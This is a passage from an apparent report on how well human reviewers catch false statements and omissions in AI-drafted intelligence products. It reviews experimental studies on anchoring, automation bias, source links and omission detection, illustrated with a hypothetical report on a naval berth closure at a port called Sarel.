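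Some participants wrote down their own answers first but still used the model's false ones. One participant, asked about benefits after retirement, first wrote that they did not have the information, then submitted a reworded version of the model's false answer after seeing it. Others had a correct answer of their own and added the model's false one to it, even when the two conflicted. Writing something down first only helps if the reviewer later checks the draft against it.

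### Tests of human-first and AI-first work

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, ran the best available test of whether order matters. They asked 393 people to play city council members and decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution dispute. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant and some untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot that had all seven documents in the first third of the time, in the last third, throughout, or not at all. Half had 10 minutes and half had 30.

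The essay score was the number of valid arguments, references to documents and judgments of the documents' trustworthiness, minus the number of errors, repetitions and pieces of invented material. Afterward, participants summarized as many of the documents as they could remember.

| When people had the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
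|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 30 minutes in total, the groups in the first and third rows differed almost only in the order of their work. One group had ten minutes with the chatbot and then twenty alone, and the other had twenty alone and then ten with the chatbot. The group that started alone scored 1.26 points higher. With 10 minutes in total, starting with the chatbot was clearly better.

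The evidence is stronger for one half of that reversal than for the other. When time was short, participants who started with the chatbot did better than those who got it late, and the difference was statistically significant. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly on the essay score, so the benefit of starting alone is a trend that a larger study might or might not confirm. The finding that the effect of order depends on the time available is much firmer.

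Recall may matter more than the essay for a reviewer, who can notice that a draft omits a report only if they remember it. At 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered about one document fewer than people who never had it, a significant difference. When the time increased from 10 to 30 minutes, people who began with the chatbot added hardly any arguments that it hadn't already given them, while people who started alone added about two. The groups rated their own thinking almost the same, so a reviewer is unlikely to notice these losses.

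The chatbot was still useful at the end. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got it late wrote less one-sided essays than those who never got it, and made about as many arguments. Eight who had argued only against the offer added an average of two arguments in its favor. However, all of these people were writing an essay, not looking for faults in a finished draft.

Not every test shows a benefit from forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose cases either before or after an AI system gave its opinion. In both arrangements, the system then wrote a comparison of the two opinions and noted where they disagreed. Accuracy was 85 percent when the AI went first, 82 percent when the clinician did, and 75 percent for clinicians with conventional resources, according to a summary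 of the trial by Everett and colleagues. In a trial of this size, a three-point gap doesn't show that either order is better. The order may have mattered less because the written comparison showed clinicians the disagreements either way. Neither arrangement clearly did better than the AI alone, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes, so it is hard to say what the clinicians' judgment added.

People can also start from a machine draft and improve it greatly. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists began with AI drafts of a report on the stability of a system of Atlantic currents. They kept most of the AI's material but wrote 58 percent of the final text. They also found many omissions, raising the number of references from 26 to 79 before a last edit cut it to 67. The work took them about 46 hours in total, compared with the 100 to 200 they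 thought would be normal.

These scientists were far from typical reviewers. They had long experience of writing such assessments, their task was to produce a report rather than approve one, and they went through 104 versions. Nobody wrote a version from scratch for comparison, so anything that both the draft and the scientists missed remains unknown. The case shows that experts can do thorough work despite anchoring on a draft, when they have enough time and are asked to write the report themselves. Agencies that adopt machine drafting to save time will be tempted to give reviewers too little time and ask them only to approve the draft.

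### The analyst drafts and the machine comments

Another way to avoid anchoring the analyst is to reverse the roles, so that the analyst writes the draft and software comments on it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took this approach in a program called REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). *Timing Matters*, a 2025 study of AI-assisted idea generation, recommends a milder version, in which designers withhold AI help until people have formed ideas of their own.

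IARPA (2022) compared the planned software to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. As the analyst works, the software would suggest relevant evidence the analyst hasn't considered and help determine which alternative explanations have the strongest support. IARPA's *REASON Proposers' Day* describes the AI's purpose as "not to do the analysis but to help analysts do it even better".

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* uses a human failure to motivate the program. Before the 2003 war, the source known as "Curveball" invented claims about Iraq's mobile biological weapons facilities, and analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence. Analysts also anchor on their own early conclusions, and a machine could help with this by pointing out, for example, that two reports contradict the second paragraph of an analyst's draft.

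For the Sarel report, the analyst would have gone through the queue and written a paragraph. If they had skipped the fuel clerk's report, the software might have shown it to them, and they could have judged it in a minute. An unhelpful suggestion would have wasted only a little time.

IARPA planned to test the systems independently. GovCon Wire reported that the program would have three phases, each with several rounds of testing on about 20 problems, and that each problem would pair a draft report with an analytic question. These tests could have shown how often the suggestions turned up important evidence. IARPA doesn't appear to have published any results.

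The AI can also anchor on the person. In the trial of 70 clinicians, the AI had instructions to reason independently even when it went second. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its output fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it went second and 3 percent when it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. Some of the overlap is ordinary agreement between competent readers, but that wouldn't explain such a large difference between going first and going second. A commenting tool should therefore list the important points in the source reports before it sees the analyst's draft, then compare the two. This saves less labor than machine drafting because the analyst still has to read and write.

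### Starting from the titles

Reviewers who can't read every report before the draft can at least read the titles. Nobody seems to have tested the following procedure, but it borrows the independent start from Zhi and colleagues' experiment and tries to avoid the way people abandoned their first answers in Ashktorab and colleagues'. For Sarel, the titles might be:

- Harbor official tells shipper Berth 4 will close for ten days
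- Imagery shows two naval supply ships at Berth 4
- Dock foreman links berth closure to yearly exercise
- Navy fuel clerk comments on exercise and loading of ships

1. Before opening the draft, the reviewer writes down what a product based on these reports ought to cover. Here that could be how long the berth will be closed, how many ships are there, why the navy wants the berth, whether the exercise is going ahead, and what the ships are loading.
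2. The reviewer saves the list, so that the draft can't quietly rewrite it.
3. The reviewer then reads the draft and marks each point as covered, missing or contradicted. The Sarel draft covers the closure and the reason for it. It has three ships where the title has two. It takes the exercise for granted, and it has nothing on loading.
4. For every point that isn't simply covered, the reviewer opens the report before deciding anything. The fuel clerk's report takes a minute to read and overturns the conclusion.
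5. The reviewer approves the draft only after writing a few words next to each missing point on why it can stay out, or adding it.

The method depends on titles that describe what the reports contain. If the fourth title were "Conversation between naval personnel", the reviewer would have no reason to expect anything about loading. The list must also include the reports that the triage tool set aside, as well as those the draft cites.

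The extra work takes perhaps five minutes for four reports and about 17 minutes for forty, plus the time to open whatever looks wrong. The 17 minutes include just under seven to read the titles at ten seconds each, five to write the list, and five to compare it with the draft. Reading all forty reports at two minutes each would take 80 minutes. These figures are guesses at working speed. The nearest measured figure comes from Zhi and colleagues' first pilot, in which people with no time limit took an average of 20 minutes to work through seven documents and write the essay.

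If the comparison turns up several unexplained gaps, the reviewer should read the reports in full rather than just their titles, because the draft may well have omitted others whose titles don't reveal their importance.

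## Checking what the draft says

After comparing the draft with the titles of the reports, the reviewer still has to check the draft's sentences. For each factual statement, the reviewer opens the cited report, finds the passage meant to support the statement and compares the two.

Reviewers are worse at checking a draft's claims against their sources than one might expect, given that they have both. They often skip the comparison, and when they do make it, they are much better at spotting a wrong digit than a claim that goes beyond its evidence.

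### Attention and effort

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A related problem, complacency, is monitoring a machine less closely than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They explain both largely through attention. People become complacent when they have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one, because they attend to the work that won't get done otherwise. Experts are susceptible as well as beginners.

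On this account, a reviewer can pass a bad draft without being lazy or gullible. An analyst with a machine draft to review, forty unread reports and a meeting at ten will probably spend less time checking the draft because it already looks finished.

The effort involved also discourages checking. Opening a source takes about a minute whether or not the sentence is wrong, but it's useful only if the sentence is wrong. If one statement in 25 is false, a reviewer who checks them all will find that the draft was right 24 times out of 25, and the work becomes even less rewarding as drafts improve.

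The classic demonstration is a simulated-flight experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 and that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

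The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3 percent. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, or 65 percent. They could have caught each of these errors by looking at another part of the screen.

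The aid still helped on average. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, and students without it to about 84. An agency that measured only overall accuracy would correctly conclude that the aid helped but would miss the new errors it introduced.

The students also underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent, yet they still followed its false instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

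Researchers in this field use "omission error" for an operator's failure to act because the machine gave no prompt. An omission in a machine draft is instead a fault in the text. The two can occur together, as when a reviewer doesn't ask about the fuel clerk because the draft doesn't mention one. But the students could see the gauge that the machine hadn't announced, while the reviewer may not have the missing report at all. Passing a false statement is closer to what the researchers call a "commission error", which is following a wrong instruction.

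The error rates don't carry over to intelligence work, because the students had a joystick in one hand and ten seconds to notice a gauge, while a reviewer can stop and read. A follow-up experiment on the same simulator is more useful because it tested remedies that an agency might try. Skitka told some of 144 students that they must verify every instruction, and for some the word "Verify" appeared beside each one. Neither measure reduced the number of false instructions they followed, and a banner reading "AI-generated, verify before use" is very close to these measures. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut the number of false instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't reduce the number of events students missed when the aid failed to announce them.

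### Checking extracted figures

The largest test of statement-by-statement checking used company reports. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted. Each screen showed a table from a company's report and a statement giving the emissions for one year and one "scope", a category such as direct emissions or emissions from purchased electricity. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the statements by hand to imitate errors that language models make.

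Everyone saw ten tables, and the researchers scored answers on the last seven, where four of the statements were wrong. People judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly, only about ten percentage points above the 57 percent they would have scored by rejecting every statement. Accepting every statement would have scored 43 percent. One confusing table lowered the average. Its statement was correct, but only 21 percent of people recognized this, because doing so required knowing two ways to count emissions from electricity.

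The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules on what counts | 31% |

The rules were printed at the bottom of every screen, so people only had to apply them, for instance by noticing that a figure did not cover the whole company. A similar fault in an intelligence draft would be a sentence that presents a dock foreman's explanation as the navy's own, even though every word in it has a counterpart in the source. If analysts show the same pattern, they are best at catching errors that software could also catch by comparing numbers, and worst at catching the ones that need a person to find them.

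Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra work discourages people from rejecting figures. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. As a result, they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent for the other participants. That difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took.

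So the added burden made people more reluctant to object without making them worse judges overall. Whether that is a problem depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A needless query takes an analyst a few minutes, while a false statement in an intelligence product can send a boarding party to a ship. An agency should therefore want its reviewers to object somewhat too often, and should make objecting easy. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge whether figures are right and others correct those judged wrong. Similarly, a drafting tool could have a button that marks a sentence as unsupported and sends it back, so the reviewer doesn't have to write a replacement on the spot.

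The offer of a bonus had no meaningful effect. Participants earned £1.95 for the task, and half could win another 75 pence if they finished in the most accurate tenth. They may already have been trying as hard as they could, or the prize may have been too small and too unlikely to matter. This result doesn't show that analysts would fail to respond to a reprimand or a promotion. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong also made no difference, so a bad first impression of the tool did not make people more careful afterward.

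Attitudes to AI mattered more than pay, age or sex. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on these attitudes a week earlier. The more skeptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, and skeptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them better checkers. Still, it gives an agency reason to consider who reviews its machine drafts, especially since asking for volunteers will probably attract the people who like the tool most.

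Nobody in the experiment read the tables without a suggested figure, so the results show how many errors people caught, but not how many of the misses were due to the suggestion and how many to the difficulty of the tables. The participants were also crowdworkers who answered a direct question about one number at a time, whereas a reviewer gets a paragraph with perhaps a dozen claims and isn't asked about each one. Analysts know their subject far better than these participants knew carbon accounting, which should help them most with the third kind of error.

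### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

The experiment most like the review of an AI-drafted intelligence report comes from medicine. American doctors answer many written messages from patients, and some health systems now have a model draft the replies, which the doctor reads, edits if necessary and sends. Like a reviewer in an intelligence office, the doctor is qualified, has other work waiting and can approve a fluent draft in a few seconds.

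In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether reviewers find seeded errors, which are faults put into a draft on purpose. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington worked through 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the replies contained an error, either an inaccurate statement or an omission that could have harmed the patient.

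epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with errors in AI-drafted patient messages, and that they sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited. The catch rate was therefore only 25 to 35 percent, counting false statements and omissions together.

At most 45 percent of the doctors, or nine out of 20, sent a bad draft untouched, yet at least 13 left the error in. So at least four doctors edited the reply and still missed the error. An agency that took edits as proof of review would have counted those replies as checked.

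Three-quarters of the doctors judged the drafts safe, and 80 percent agreed that they reduced mental workload. Their views were understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no seeded error. But a reviewer's general impression that a tool is safe comes mostly from its good drafts, so it is little evidence that the reviewer would notice a bad one.

Twenty doctors from one hospital system are a small sample, and no real patient was waiting for these replies. Doctors might read more carefully when someone could be hurt, or less carefully on an ordinary evening with sixty messages left. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, points out that correcting drafts takes time. If fixing drafts uses up the time the tool was supposed to save, reviewers have a reason to fix less.

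Review can work very well when a draft is easy to compare with its source. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinical records, cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. A transcript gives the reviewer a clear standard, because the speaker either said a word or didn't. Much of an intelligence draft is harder to check, because the model has selected, condensed and combined material from its sources, and the reviewer has to judge whether the result represents them fairly.

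### Evidence from military settings

Two recent experiments recruited future officers or students of intelligence. Neither asked anyone to review a draft.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received a recommendation, which they usually believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong.

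The cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as the public did. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6 percent when it was still in development. The public's rate was nearly the same in both cases. In the easier trials, where people could verify the answer from the picture, the public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9 percent of cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may be the reason.

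The cadets may have resisted bad advice mainly because they were better than the public at recognizing aircraft, or had tried harder to learn how. In the practice round, before any advice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, which is about what guessing between two answers would produce. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can recognize the aircraft. The surveys were also three years apart, with the public answering in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

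This would be mildly encouraging for a reviewer, because it suggests that competence at the underlying task protects people from a machine's mistakes. That fits the difficulty crowdworkers had with the accounting rules. The cadets were also warier of AI's accuracy than the public, like the successful skeptics in the emissions experiment. But they formed their own answer before seeing a recommendation of a word or two, whereas a reviewer who opens a draft first has no answer of their own to defend.

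The other experiment used material closer to that of intelligence work. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 students on a German master's course in intelligence and security 50 news articles about the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing and a third were irrelevant. The students had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions, citing at least one source for each answer, and five more to judge how likely various claims were. Half used a language-model tool that answered questions, summarized articles and highlighted names and places. The rest used an ordinary keyword search.

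Students with the tool gave better answers and probability estimates closer to those of experts, but were no more confident in their sources than the other group. For such small numbers, this is decent evidence that the tool helps people work through many reports under time pressure. We can learn little from it about checking, because the students wrote their answers in their own words and no one planted errors in the tool's output for them to find.

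While building the tool, Nitzl and colleagues tried different settings for the summaries and found that the model added too much "world knowledge" from its training data. A model summarizing a report on Sarel might add that the berth is the deepest in the port. This could well be true, and an analyst who knows the port would accept it. It would still be a false statement in the sense used here, because the cited report doesn't support it, and a reader would believe that an intercept had confirmed something that came only from the model's training data. Expertise makes this fault harder to catch, because an analyst who already believes the claim has less reason to look for it in the source, which is the only way to notice the fault.

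### Too little trust and too little effort

In other research, people seem to do the opposite and give machines too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true or false, given an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that when the AI gave statements an 80 percent chance of being true, about 80 percent of them were.

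When the AI was confident, people did worse than they would have by accepting its answer. At least 7.7 percent of their wrong answers came from badly combining the AI's estimate with what they knew. The researchers attributed this almost entirely to overconfidence. People gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of the information they found.

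Both results can hold because gathering evidence and weighing it are separate steps. A checker can look at less evidence because the AI's stated confidence is high, and then give too much weight to what they find. Suppose an AI gives a statement a 95 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 19 to 1. Because of that figure, a checker who would normally search for five minutes stops after one, having found a web page that seems to contradict the statement. If such a page turns up three times as often for false statements as for true ones, the odds should fall to 19 to 3, or about 86 percent, and the checker should still answer "true". But if the checker treats the page as ten times as strong as it is, the odds become 19 to 30, or about 39 percent, and the answer becomes "false".

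The students in the flight simulator showed a similar mix, underrating the aid but following it anyway. In a draft review, both faults could occur on one page. An analyst who has covered Sarel for ten years might strike out a correct sentence because it doesn't match their memory of how the navy behaves, then pass the next nine because they sound right. Telling this analyst to trust the machine either more or less would make one of these mistakes more likely, whereas opening the cited reports would deal with both.

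Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement for their task was for the AI to decide the cases where it was confident and for people to decide the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for the remaining cases added almost nothing. Copying this arrangement for intelligence drafts would be premature. It requires a calibrated probability for each statement, and a model that writes "three supply ships" in a draft normally doesn't provide one. The experiment also counted all errors equally, but in an intelligence report a false claim about a nuclear cargo matters far more than one about the length of a berth closure.

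### What source links do

If reviewers need to open the sources, a draft should make that easy, most obviously with a link after each statement. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and another common feature, the model's explanation of its answer. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources.

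Explanations made people rely more on the answers, including the wrong ones. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they also reduced reliance on wrong ones. This is an unusually good result, since most of the warnings and highlights in Bo and colleagues' trial changed how much people relied on answers without making that reliance more appropriate.

A draft full of links hasn't necessarily been checked. People reported more confidence in their own answers when sources or explanations were present, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on the links. Source notes can therefore reassure readers who never open them. Kim and colleagues also cite an evaluation of AI search engines whose answers frequently had inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Inside an agency's system, software could easily detect an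 invented report number. A much more likely problem is a link to a real report on the right subject that doesn't quite support the sentence, which a reviewer can find only by reading the report.

How the link works probably matters too, although this experiment didn't test it. If a link opens a twelve-page report at page one, the reviewer may give up before finding the supporting line. A link that jumps to that line is quicker, but a reviewer who reads only that line could miss a translator's note just below it saying that the speaker seemed to be joking. The best link would open the report at the supporting line with the surrounding text in view.

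People also relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and those contradictions arose naturally from the models the researchers used. Reviewers have good reason to distrust a draft that contradicts itself, but they learn very little from finding no contradiction, because most of the wrong answers were coherent.

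### One sentence and its source

Suppose a later draft on Sarel contains this sentence, with a link to the first intercept:

> The navy has confirmed that it will close Sarel's port to merchant ships for at least ten days.

The reviewer follows the link and finds what the harbor official said to the shipping company:

> They tell us the navy is taking Berth 4. Merchant ships can't use it for ten days from Monday. You can have Berth 5 or 6.

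The sentence fails when a reviewer checks it a few words at a time, though the navy, the closure, the merchant ships and the ten days are all in the intercept. A reviewer who glanced at it or checked only the numbers would be satisfied.

| In the draft | In the intercept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The navy has confirmed | A harbor official repeats what someone told the harbor | Not supported |
| close Sarel's port | The navy is taking Berth 4, and two other berths are open | False |
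| to merchant ships | No merchant ships | Supported |
| for at least ten days | For ten days | "At least" is not supported |

The second row does the most damage. A navy that closes a whole port to trade may be preparing for war, while one that takes a single berth has inconvenienced a shipping company. The first row matters as well, because "confirmed" turns a secondhand remark into an official statement, and a reader would have no reason to ask for further evidence. The comparison takes a minute or two, and the reviewer can then write a sentence that the intercept does support:

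> A harbor official told a shipping company that the navy is closing Berth 4 to merchant ships for ten days.

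## Finding what the draft leaves out

Checking each statement against its source doesn't reveal what a draft leaves out. A reviewer could check every line about Sarel correctly and never learn of the fuel clerk's call, because nothing in the draft leads to it.

One would therefore expect reviewers to catch far fewer omissions than false statements. Experiments on how people reason about missing information and tests of AI checkers both support this expectation. A direct comparison of human reviewers does not support it, but that comparison is small and comes from a setting where omissions are unusually easy to notice.

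### Why it takes more work

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers looking for omissions have "no fixed set of claims to verify". They can check the claims in a draft by looking up each one, but to find an omission they have to go through the source reports, decide which of them matter, and see whether the draft covers those. Most of the material a draft omits should be omitted, so an uncited report isn't a fault in itself.

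Checking a draft for omissions can take much more work than checking it for unsupported statements. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe software that marks sentences in an AI-written medical summary that the patient's record may not support, and sentences in the record that the summary may have wrongly left out. On one hospital's discharge summaries, it caught 95 percent of the unsupported sentences by marking about 8 sentences per summary. To catch 91 percent of the omissions, it had to mark about 236 sentences per record, or two-thirds of the whole record. For short radiology reports, it marked about 1 sentence per summary and 2 per record. The extra work seems to depend largely on the amount of source material, and an intelligence product can draw on hundreds of reports.

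People also have to agree on what matters. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two advanced models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. The grades agreed barely more often than chance, but much more often with a written rubric. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial AI tools that write up medical consultations, found at least one verified failure in 28 to 97 percent of notes, depending on the standard. An agency that announces an omission rate for its drafting tool therefore tells people very little unless it also explains what it counted.

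A draft can leave out information because the model never received it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* mentions that the tool could take in only a limited amount of text, so it may have left things out because it never received the relevant notes. This is another reason to give reviewers a list of what the model received.

Some omissions happen before the raw report exists. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers ran two AI note-takers on staged medical visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. Six or seven of the interpreter's nine omissions carried over into the notes, depending on the tool, but only one of four additions did. Nearly all the errors in relaying the patient's words carried over, but only two or three in ten of the errors in relaying the clinician's words did, presumably because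 the tools could use the clinician's original words. These numbers are tiny, but a reviewer who reads every raw report still won't find a remark that a linguist left out of a translated intercept.

### Missing branches on a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can fail. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three researchers published in 1978, which used a fault tree for a car that won't start. The tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), each with its own list of causes, and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The researchers showed other students a tree with three of the six main branches removed.

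Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 percent of failures to "all other problems" and 39 percent to starting, ignition and mischief. If those who saw the tree without these three branches had noticed the gap, they would have attributed 46.8 percent to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14 percent.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave | Share of the missing causes they moved to "other" |
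|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The instructions had told everyone that the branches "probably don't cover all possibilities". A general warning that a draft may be incomplete is much the same, so I wouldn't expect it to work any better.

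The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, moved 41 percent of the missing causes to "other", while students who saw the same cut tree moved 16 percent. Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but expertise seems to have helped, though the numbers are rough because there were only 29 mechanics. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles for CIA analysts, also noted that the effect was much greater for non-mechanics. Heuer thought analysts would probably find gaps harder to recognize than the mechanics did, because intelligence is less orderly than a diagram of a car.

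A second study by the same researchers replicated the result. It also found that people who saw a tree with branches removed gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. The Sarel draft errs in the same direction, because leaving out a sign of trouble makes trouble seem less likely.

There is some dispute about why people don't adjust for causes missing from a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people fail to think of the missing causes. Ambiguity means that they assign those causes to a remaining branch, for example by counting a worn starter as a battery problem, so some of their apparent failure to notice omissions would come from how the categories are defined. Credibility means that they assume whoever drew the tree included everything important.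 The right remedy for an agency would depend on the explanation. Prompts would help a reviewer who can't think of what is missing, but a reviewer who trusts the model's selection needs to know how the model made it.

Psychologists have found a similar weakness in learning, called the feature-positive effect. People trying to work out what distinguishes one set of pictures from another find the answer fairly quickly when the target set has a mark that the other set lacks. They take much longer when the mark is missing from the target set instead, and some never find the answer. An editor who reads good and bad drafts for years might therefore learn to recognize an overconfident phrase but not learn what the bad drafts tended to lack.

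### What AI summaries leave out

The study of machine summaries closest to intelligence work is *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), from Google's security team. The team had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize investigators' records of 50 past incidents, such as malware infections and phishing attacks. Fifteen security analysts read the records of some of these incidents and then compared the AI's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. They made 211 comparisons between July and December 2024.

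The analysts complained of missing details in the AI's summary in 73 comparisons, or 35 percent, and of false or imprecise statements in 42 percent. For malware, they complained of missing details in 62 percent of comparisons. One analyst objected that the AI hadn't mentioned the lack of evidence that anyone had used a stolen key, which a reader would want to know when deciding how worried to be.

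*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* lists normal findings, patients' reported symptoms and their social circumstances among the things AI note-takers omit most often. In intelligence, the equivalent of a normal finding is a report that nothing happened, such as "the ships did not leave port". It may be the most important report of the night but is easy to mistake for filler, so reviewers should probably look first for reports of this kind that the draft doesn't cite.

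The analysts had a second summary beside the first, so anything that only the second contained stood out. The 35 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many omissions a reviewer would find in ordinary work. The figure is also old, since it is based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast model, and Google has since released several generations of better ones.

Newer figures suggest that models now invent less but still leave things out. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. An earlier evaluation of GPT-4's emergency department summaries found omissions in 47 percent of them and hallucinations in 42 percent. These studies used different tasks and standards, so they don't establish a trend. But if models do keep inventing less, a reviewer who has learned to look for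 inventions will find fewer errors in drafts that may still have serious gaps.

### How many omissions reviewers catch

The best evidence that people are no worse at finding omissions than other errors comes from a test with planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that doctors in a study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This is apparently the study in which 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Fox and colleagues conclude that trouble with omissions seems to be characteristic of AI checkers rather than of reviewing in general.

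I think that conclusion is too broad. A sample of 20 doctors is too small to settle it. If 6 of 20 catch a fault, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent, so the two kinds of fault could still differ widely in how often they are caught. The doctors also had an advantage that most intelligence reviewers lack. A doctor who reads a reply about chest pain knows that it should tell the patient when to call an ambulance, and can notice that it doesn't without opening any source. Even an analyst who knows a great deal about Sarel's navy would have to read the sources to learn that a fuel clerk made a phone call on Tuesday.

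In a preliminary study of 75 reviews by three clinicians, Bedi and colleagues asked the clinicians to mark missing content. On their own, the clinicians found 50.4 percent of the omissions. With the software's flags on the screen, they found 60.3 percent themselves, and the clinicians and software together found 79 percent. The reviews took no longer with the flags. The 79 percent is an upper limit on what the clinicians would have corrected, because it includes omissions that only the software flagged.

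People who look for omissions with the source in front of them may find about half. The doctors who reviewed messages caught 25 to 35 percent, but their task was simply to get a reply ready to send. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the instructions caused the gap. Still, an agency can easily ask reviewers "what is missing?", which is a different request from "is this all right to send?"

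Kramer and colleagues found that analysts could also repair incomplete drafts. When analysts edited 75 AI summaries with the incident records open, they reported adding at least a moderate amount of detail to 43 percent of them. Two other analysts compared the edited summaries with the original summaries, which people had written alone, and preferred the edited version 77 percent of the time and the original 11 percent. This is encouraging, but the records were short enough that an analyst could read them and finish a summary in about three minutes.

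### Asking another model what is missing

A second model can check the draft against the sources for missing facts, but in a test on clinical notes, AI checkers were much worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. Fox and colleagues used 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was intact, and in the other the researchers had removed, added or altered a fact. The checkers read the transcript of the consultation and scored the notes. Across eight designs, they gave the flawed note the lower score at a rate of 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact had been added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when one had been removed. Guessing would give 0.5.

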